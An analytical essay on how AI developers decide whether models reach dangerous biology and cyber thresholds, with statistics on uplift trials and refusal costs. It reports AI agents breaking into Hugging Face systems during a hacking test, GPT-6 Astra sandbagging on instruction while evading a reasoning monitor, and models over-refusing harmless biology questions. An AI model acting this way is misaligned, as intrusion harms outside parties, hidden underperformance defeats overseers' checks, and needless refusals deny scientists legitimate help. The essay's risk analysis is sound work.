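OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the agent's effect was greater than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the study found no sign of a large effect. Failing to find an effect is usually weak evidence that there is none, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real one. But these p-values are so high that a test in the opposite direction would give roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is decent evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6. The results do not rule out a moderate effect on the abrin quiz, where people with the agent scored almost six points higher.

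The larger problem is that participants used a pre-release version of the product rather than a model without safeguards. If they got little help, the model may have been unable to help much, or it may have refused. OpenAI therefore reported the study in its section on safeguards, as some reassurance that novices could not easily get dangerous help from the agent. The study provides almost no evidence about whether the underlying model had reached High.

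### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels." To handle uncertainty about whether a model has reached one, the company pairs its tests with lower alert thresholds, which a model should reach first. Reaching an alert threshold prompts a closer assessment and a plan for responding, but it does not establish that the model has the dangerous capability.

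In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons longer before answering. The model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not established whether the model had also reached the critical capability level, so it added protections as a precaution.

An alert threshold partly serves the purpose of the safety margin that Anthropic dropped in 2024. It is also easier to apply than a duty to rule a capability out, because testers only have to check whether a score has passed the threshold. But the level of caution then depends on where the threshold is set. If Google sets it too high, or the test behind it misses an important skill, a model can stay below the threshold even though no one has shown that it is safe.

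### Astra and the Critical threshold

In 2026, OpenAI extended its cautious treatment to cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in that category in February (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In March, it applied the corresponding safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, building on those for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By July, it was treating all three models in a new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

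The Critical threshold is a more demanding test of a precautionary rule because it affects a model that OpenAI is still building. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

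The framework gave OpenAI better grounds for this than it had for ChatGPT agent. It required additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, so the company did not have to wait for proof. But the framework also called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done in 2025. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, still described the revision as planned.

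According to the same post, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these precautions partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response to an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident made it harder to dismiss the danger from a model still in testing.

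By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

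The change from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding took less than four weeks. In cybersecurity, testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers have to infer the answer from quizzes, simulations and laboratory work on harmless substitutes.

### "Treated as High" in biology, a year later

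OpenAI said in 2025 that it was treating GPT-5, like ChatGPT agent, as High in biology without definitive evidence. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still had no proof that the new model had High capability. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, two of which might be saturated. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, though further laboratory studies of human uplift might change that conclusion.

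Astra exceeded one of the thresholds only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. A model that declines a question may well know the answer, so OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra's score rose from 63 per cent to 90 per cent with this adjustment, against a threshold of 80. The difference is 16 questions that Astra did not fully answer. When it is unclear whether the model knows an answer, this method assumes that it does, but that is a poor substitute for measuring what the model knows. OpenAI's framework had called for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

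Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, scored 41 per cent on the open-ended protocol test, or 45 per cent with refusals counted as correct. Both scores were below the 54 per cent threshold and still close to the median scientist's 42 per cent. ChatGPT agent had fallen short of that median more than a year earlier.

OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical threshold in biology. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests, three of them new, so the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. That conclusion assumes the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions in that test, and OpenAI did not find that it had chosen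 to underperform on the biology tests. But the company admitted that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

The wording of OpenAI's findings has changed as follows.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Does not reach High | Does not reach High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High |
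| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "Reaches" High, and "precautionarily treated as High" | Reaches Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Meets High | Meets Critical |

In the summary of its document on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model reached High in biology, but in the detailed section it wrote that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. The summary for GPT-6.2, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), uses "meet" for both categories. Because OpenAI had been inconsistent before, that word alone is not good evidence that it had by then proved the biological capability. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, observed that scores on the High-level biology tests had dropped slightly.

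SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, also found no "distinct step change" in biology, but a mixture of changes from earlier models. Two outside pandemic experts who tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards reported that it was weak at this, according to extracts in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). These findings count against a Critical rating, but the measurements remain unsettled. In another new test, which simulated several weeks of laboratory work, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms on its own, and OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident that they didn't.

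## Costs of wrongly clearing a model and of wrongly restricting it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put safeguards on models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Whether that was sensible depends on how likely the danger was and how much harm each mistake would have done. Clearing a dangerous model exposes people to attacks, while restricting a harmless one wastes money and withholds useful answers.

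### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. L is the harm to expect if it does and nobody adds safeguards, e is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost, including the cost to users who lose legitimate answers. Without safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, it is C plus the harm that still gets through, which is p(1 − e)L. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when

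C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL).

L already accounts for the chance that nobody attempts an attack. For example, if an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and an unprotected model with the capability would create a 1 per cent chance of an attack, L is $10 billion.

In this invented example, the harm from a dangerous model, L, is $10 billion. Filters cost $50 million and prevent half the harm, so they save $5 billion if the model is dangerous and are worth adding when the chance of danger, p, is above 1 per cent. A pause costs $5 billion and prevents all the harm, so it beats doing nothing only when p is above 50 per cent. A developer that puts p at 10 per cent should add the filters but not pause. The table gives the expected loss in billions of dollars.

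| Chance that the model is dangerous | No safeguards | Filters | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 3.05 | 5 |

When p is 60 per cent, the pause is better than nothing but worse than the filters. It costs $4.95 billion more than the filters, and the only additional harm it prevents is the $5 billion they would miss, so it is the best choice only when p is above 99 per cent. Anyone arguing for a pause therefore has to show both that the model is probably dangerous and that cheaper safeguards would fail.

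The rule also affects who should bear the burden of proof. In this example, a developer can leave the filters off only if it has evidence that p is below 1 per cent, which amounts to a restrictive default. To justify a pause, somebody has to show that the model is probably dangerous, which amounts to a permissive default. A developer can sensibly use both defaults for the same model.

Real developers don't know L to within a factor of ten, and whether the filters are worth adding depends heavily on it. If L were $1 trillion, they would be worth adding at any p above 0.01 per cent, but if it were $100 million, they would at best break even. People who agree about a model's test scores can still disagree about restricting it because they assume different values of L.

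### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical matter, so Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science. He wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

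Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds it free of active virus, which makes it fairly probable that the whole batch is good. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. If the laboratory only declares the batch good or bad, its verdict will be wrong for one of them.

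Jeffrey's point applies to AI testing. In the invented example, a 3 per cent chance of danger justifies adding filters but not pausing. Decision-makers can make both choices from a report of "3 per cent", but not from a report that the capability has or hasn't been "ruled out".

Rudner's answer to this was that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 per cent, and again has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that his own view had difficulties that might be fatal, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable.

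In practice, ethical judgments can also affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes three evaluations of the same rat liver slides, from a 1978 study of the industrial pollutant dioxin, that produced three different sets of tumour counts. In the third, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation. Pathologists risk needless regulation if they count every borderline growth as cancer, and harm to public health if they count none. Officials who see only the totals can't tell which risk the pathologists chose to take.

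AI testers have borderline cases too, such as the biology questions that GPT-6 Astra refused and OpenAI counted as correct. Someone who estimated p from that adjusted score and also demanded a very low p before clearing the model would count the same caution twice. OpenAI published both scores, so readers can make the adjustment themselves.

Some risk analysts want to keep values out of the assessment and bring them in only at the decision stage. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) replies that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The decision rule above is a formal method that takes p as given. It can help a developer decide what to do with an estimate, but not how to treat the doubtful cases that went into it.

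### The error rate in drug trials

Drug regulators such as the American FDA have much better data on the harm caused by mistakes. A conventional trial limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do the least expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and has no good treatment, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual limit.

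*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, shows where such figures come from. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on how much death and disability the disease causes among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of treatment, measured the same way, scored 0.07. For someone with pancreatic cancer, missing out on a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, but for someone with prostate cancer, taking the useless drug is slightly worse.

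A limit of 25 per cent would give a useless drug a 25 per cent chance of approval. About a fifth of approved drugs would then be useless, because Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all drugs entering these trials work, and nearly all of those would pass. AI developers also need to distinguish the chance that a test clears a dangerous model from the chance that a cleared model is dangerous, which depends in part on how likely the danger was before the test.

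The analysis also accounts for the harm of waiting for evidence. Every extra patient in a trial delays a working drug for everyone else, so the 2015 version recommends 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. Waiting for better evidence about an AI model does similar harm. If the model is already on sale without safeguards, the public is at risk in the meantime, and if the developer holds it back, users go without it. Releasing it with filters while the studies continue avoids much of both harms.

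Developers cannot copy this method directly because they have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate L. But Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran their calculation backwards, to find the disease for which the usual 2.5 per cent would be right. For one common trial design, the disease would have to affect about 17,500 people and be milder than any of the 25 they had studied. Outsiders could similarly work out the value of L implied by a developer's decisions. A company that declined to add the $50 million filters at a 5 per cent chance of danger would be acting as if L were no more than $2 billion, and critics could ask whether it believed that.

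### Precaution and its own risks

People who favour restrictive defaults often appeal to the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that under a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread statement. It called for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

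The Rio version is compatible with the decision rule, because it rejects only one excuse for inaction and still requires a measure to be worth its cost. The Wingspread version does not mention cost. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called strong versions like this "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. An AI filter that stops someone from making a weapon may also stop someone else from making a vaccine, and the principle requires precautions against both the weapon and the loss of the vaccine.

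Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seemed to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they pay too little attention to how unlikely a disaster is or to a regulation's other effects. People can imagine a pandemic more easily than a cure nobody has discovered.

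This is a good objection to ignoring the costs of precaution but a much weaker one to a restrictive default, because a developer still has to do something when the evidence is inconclusive, and one of the two mistakes may be far worse than the other. Sunstein himself accepted that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism.

Sunstein later defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When regulators face irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gave some reasons to expect too little precaution in such cases. People sometimes underestimate how much a small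 chance of an enormous loss matters, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

A developer that releases a model with filters can remove them later, but publishing the model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Restrictions can also do irreversible harm. If a pause delays a medical discovery by a year, some of the patients who needed it will die before it arrives.

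Sunstein also distinguished between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. The decision rule can't be applied if nobody can defend any value of p. One alternative is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst outcome costs $10 billion with no safeguards, $5.05 billion with filters and $5 billion with a pause. The pause is therefore the minimax choice, and would be even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

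Jeffrey considered the minimax rule extremely pessimistic because it treats nature as an opponent that wants the worst for the person deciding. He allowed that such caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. Attackers are opponents and will look for the weakest safeguard, so it is reasonable to assume the worst about what they will try. But no opponent decided whether the model has the capability, so there is no similar reason to assume that it does.

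A developer often doesn't need an exact probability. If it knows only that p is between 2 and 40 per cent, then under the rule it should use the filters and should not pause, wherever p falls in that range. I think this is the best reply to Sunstein where safeguards are cheap, but it doesn't support expensive ones.

### What refusals cost biologists

Filters do little harm only if they let most legitimate work through. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues measured this for 52 models from ten developers in *BioTIER* (2026). Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 questions. A model should refuse to answer 398 of these for the general public, such as how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. The other 144 were harmless, though many were about nearby topics such as virology and biosafety. The researchers asked each model every question ten times. SecureBio, where they work, now repeats the test regularly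 and published later scores in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Restricted questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29, 2026 | About 99% | 37.3% |
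| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5, 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models, and the questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrongly refused were concentrated in topics close to the dangerous ones. Opus 5.5's score of 37.3 per cent therefore means that people who work on such topics, including some who work on defences against disease, were likely to have trouble, but not that the model refused most ordinary biology.

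Within a week, Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless questions, while refusing restricted ones almost as often as before. Anthropic said it had been reducing its classifiers' false positives, and it has also loosened the biology filters on Claude Fable 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 per cent of restricted questions to refusing 73.5 per cent between two runs in 2026, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Developers can evidently reduce one kind of error without increasing the other by as much. However, the test uses single, direct questions and no jailbreaks, so it could miss a loss of protection against more determined attackers.

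The scores also leave out some of the harm from restricting a model. The 398 restricted questions include 149 about research methods with both good and bad uses, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to these, but a model that refuses them for everybody gets full marks. Giving scientists separate access would lower C, though developers would have to deal with shared passwords, false identities and the difficulty of checking users' intentions.

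The percentages also don't show how many people a filter affects. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 100 legitimate questions for each dangerous one it caught. Some of the people blocked would rephrase the question or look the answer up, and others might abandon a useful experiment. Marshall and colleagues list how much filters actually hinder scientists as a question for future work. A second test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), comes somewhat closer to measuring this by giving AI agents 61 routine research tasks alongside 46 that conceal a hazard.

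A filter on Claude prevents less harm, and hinders scientists less, when people can use other companies' models instead. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so both attackers and scientists whom Claude turns away can ask another model. They lose the difference in quality between Claude and the other model, which BioTIER does not measure because it records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

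### Who pays for each mistake

A biological attack would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the company whose model helped the attacker. The company would bear only a fraction of the harm, through lost money and reputation. Suppose it expects to bear a tenth and pays the full $50 million for the filters. L is then $1 billion for the company, so it gains from adding the filters only when p is above 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for society as a whole. If p were 5 per cent, the company would choose not to add filters that the public would want.

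The costs of restriction also fall partly on outsiders, such as scientists who don't get answers and patients who would have benefited from their work. A company that ignores these costs will restrict its models somewhat more readily than it should. The two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A regulator has different incentives from a company. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from an American free-market foundation, argues that the FDA has reason to be too cautious. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug it approves, but nobody knows which patients would have been saved by a good drug it didn't approve. An AI regulator could expect similar blame for clearing a model that somebody used in an attack, and little blame for research that its restrictions prevented. Moving the decision from a company to a regulator might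 therefore replace too little caution with too much.

Repeated false alarms can also damage a developer's credibility, even when each decision was right. If a developer correctly puts the chance of danger at 2 per cent for each of 50 models, it should add the cheap filters to all of them, and on average 49 of the models will turn out to be harmless. Outsiders may conclude that the developer exaggerates and take less notice when it has strong evidence about the next model. They may also be too quick to call a warning a false alarm, since a year without an attack could mean that the model was harmless, that nobody tried to misuse it or that the filters worked.

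Developers could protect their credibility by publishing the probability behind each precaution, as Jeffrey's argument suggests. A statement that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous is much harder to mistake for a claim that it is. Once better tests had been run on the older models, outsiders could check whether about one in 50 of those given a 2 per cent chance had the dangerous capability.

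## Statistics: why a negative result may not show absence

A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards has to estimate the chance that it is dangerous. Some of the best evidence comes from trials in which novices attempt a task with or without the model. Most of these trials are small, so luck can easily hide a real effect or produce a false one. Statistical tests allow for luck, but they usually treat "no effect" as the default, so a developer can mistake an unclear result for evidence that the model makes no difference.

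### The usual test starts from "no help"

Suppose 40 novices attempt a laboratory task, 20 with only the internet and 20 with a model as well. Five people (25 per cent) succeed in the internet group and six (30 per cent) in the model group. The usual analysis starts from the null hypothesis that the model doesn't help, which researchers keep unless the data contradict it strongly enough.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, and in this example it is about 0.36. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis, and call the result significant, only when the p-value is below a significance level of 0.05, so here they would report no significant difference. A p-value of 0.36 does not mean there is a 36 per cent chance that the model is useless, because the calculation assumes that it is.

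Power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. If the model raised the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial with 20 people per group would detect this only about 40 per cent of the time. With 100 people per group, it would do so about 93 per cent of the time.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the 40 novices, the interval runs from a 23-point fall in the success rate to a 33-point rise. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but it did not rule out a very large one.

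This null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict the model. A developer that clears its models whenever a trial finds no significant effect also benefits from running small trials, because they rarely find one.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. They described a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference the researchers cared about. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

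Small trials can also miss real benefits. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 per cent. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there was positive evidence for it. But they doubted that a lack of evidence could justify inaction over threats to public health, such as the possible spread of "mad cow disease" to people. Seven months after their paper was published, the British government announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

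Trials of AI uplift have often been smaller than the bleeding trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) listed nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Six found no significant effect, and three of those had at most ten people or teams in each group.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

To put the burden of proof on the developer, researchers can start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model gives at least a certain amount of help. The test then has four steps:

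1. Before the trial, choose a margin, which is the smallest uplift that would matter. Suppose it is 20 percentage points.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true uplift is 20 points or more.
3. Run the trial and calculate the highest uplift reasonably compatible with the results, which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval.
4. If that limit is below 20 points, reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the uplift is smaller than the margin. If it isn't, the developer has not ruled the uplift out.

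Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because drug companies use it to show that a new drug is no more than a set margin worse than an old one. Researchers use an equivalence test to show that an effect is neither much above nor much below zero. For dangerous capabilities, only the upper limit matters. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals to biologists who want to show that an effect is too small to be meaningful.

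The table applies both null hypotheses to the invented trial and to another ten times as large, with the same success rates of 25 and 30 per cent.

| Novices per group | Null: no help | Null: at least 20 points of help | Upper limit on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not rejected (p = 0.36) | Not rejected (p = 0.14) | 28 points |
| 200 | Not rejected (p = 0.13) | Rejected (p < 0.001) | 12 points |

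The small trial can't reject either claim, so it leaves the model in the zone of ambiguity. A developer that starts by assuming "no help" would release the model without safeguards, while one that starts by assuming "at least 20 points" would add them.

The margin has to be above zero because no trial can show that a model gives exactly no help. Whoever chooses the margin is deciding how much help to attackers is acceptable. If it were 10 points instead of 20, even the larger trial would not be enough to clear the model, because its results are compatible with an uplift of 12 points. Statistics cannot determine the right margin, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

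Reversing the null hypothesis guards against false reassurance from small trials but not from badly run ones. If people in the internet group secretly use a chatbot, or nobody tries very hard, the two groups will score about the same and the trial may rule out a real effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use it outside the test.

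### The interval around Claude Opus 4's uplift

The uplift of 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial came from average scores of 63 per cent ± 13 with Claude Opus 4 and 25 per cent ± 13 without it, but Anthropic did not define "±" in its account of the trial.

The symbol could stand for a standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, or a standard error, which measures how much a group's average would vary from one trial to the next. It could also stand for half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is about two standard errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist for machine-learning papers, under which researchers should make clear whether they are reporting standard deviations or standard errors.

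The following calculation, which is not Anthropic's, uses a standard approximation for the ratio of two averages. It assumes nine people in each group because Anthropic gave the group size as eight to ten.

If ± is a standard deviation, the standard error of each average is 13/√9, or 4.33 points. That is 0.173 of the internet group's average and 0.069 of the Opus 4 group's. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

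√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186.

The natural logarithm of 2.53 is 0.928, so the 95 per cent interval on the logarithmic scale is

0.928 ± 1.96 × 0.186, or about 0.56 to 1.29.

Converting back gives an uplift of between 1.8 and 3.6. For the other two meanings, the standard error of each average is 6.63 points (13/1.96) and 13 points respectively. The table also gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 42 per cent ± 11.

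| Meaning of ± | Opus 4, uplift 2.53 | Sonnet 4, uplift 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 contain 2.8, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out an uplift at its lower bar. Only the widest contains the upper bar of 5, and it also contains 1, the value for no uplift. If ± is a standard error, a developer testing against the usual null hypothesis could have reported "no significant uplift" for a model whose users scored two and a half times as high as the control group.

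Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, had an uplift of 1.70. This is well below 2.8, but the interval excludes 2.8 only if ± is a standard deviation. If ± is the half-width of an interval, the result is borderline, and if it is a standard error, the trial rules out very little. Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift as significant for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. Both would be significant if ± were a standard deviation, so they probably interpreted it in a way that gives a wider interval. Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, but readers can't tell how much this trial added.

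The approximation is rough for groups of nine because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. A method designed for small samples would give somewhat wider intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the theorem when testing language models with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A much larger trial could have excluded an uplift of 2.8. If ± is a standard deviation and Opus 4's true uplift is 2.53, Anthropic would have needed about 260 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

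### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model or its users fail in all n attempts at a task. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still reasonably compatible with the failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. That p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

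A hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 3 per cent, and excluding a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300. Even 1 per cent may be too high if there are many attackers, because at that rate 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The critical failures in every plan written with Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial sound like strong evidence that the model was not dangerous. But if nine people used Opus 4, the results are compatible with as many as 28 per cent of such users producing a plan without a critical failure. (The rule of three gives 33 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

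The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers can easily collect 300 failures by running a model 30 times on each of ten tasks, but a model that fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail it every time. The later runs then say little about how the model would do on an eleventh task. A common formula for the number of independent attempts that such data are worth is

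n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of attempts per task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If r is 0.5, the 300 failures are worth about 19 independent ones and leave room for a success rate of around 15 per cent. If every attempt fails, testers can't estimate r from the results, so they have to assume a value. All 300 attempts may also share a poor prompt or a missing tool.

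Repeated attempts at the same question also make ordinary test scores look too precise. Standard errors that account for this repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report, according to work by Miller cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until 2026, public studies of whether AI helps novices with biology mostly tested written plans and answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

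The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

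The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The p-value was 0.76. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

| Task | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
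| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The interval for the main measure excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. A test that reversed the null hypothesis would therefore clear these models with a threefold margin but not with a twofold one. The trial also excludes a rise of more than about 7 percentage points. It narrowly excludes a ratio of 2.8, but Anthropic chose that threshold for scores on written plans, and a 2.8-fold rise in the number of people who can make a virus would be far more alarming than the same rise in scores.

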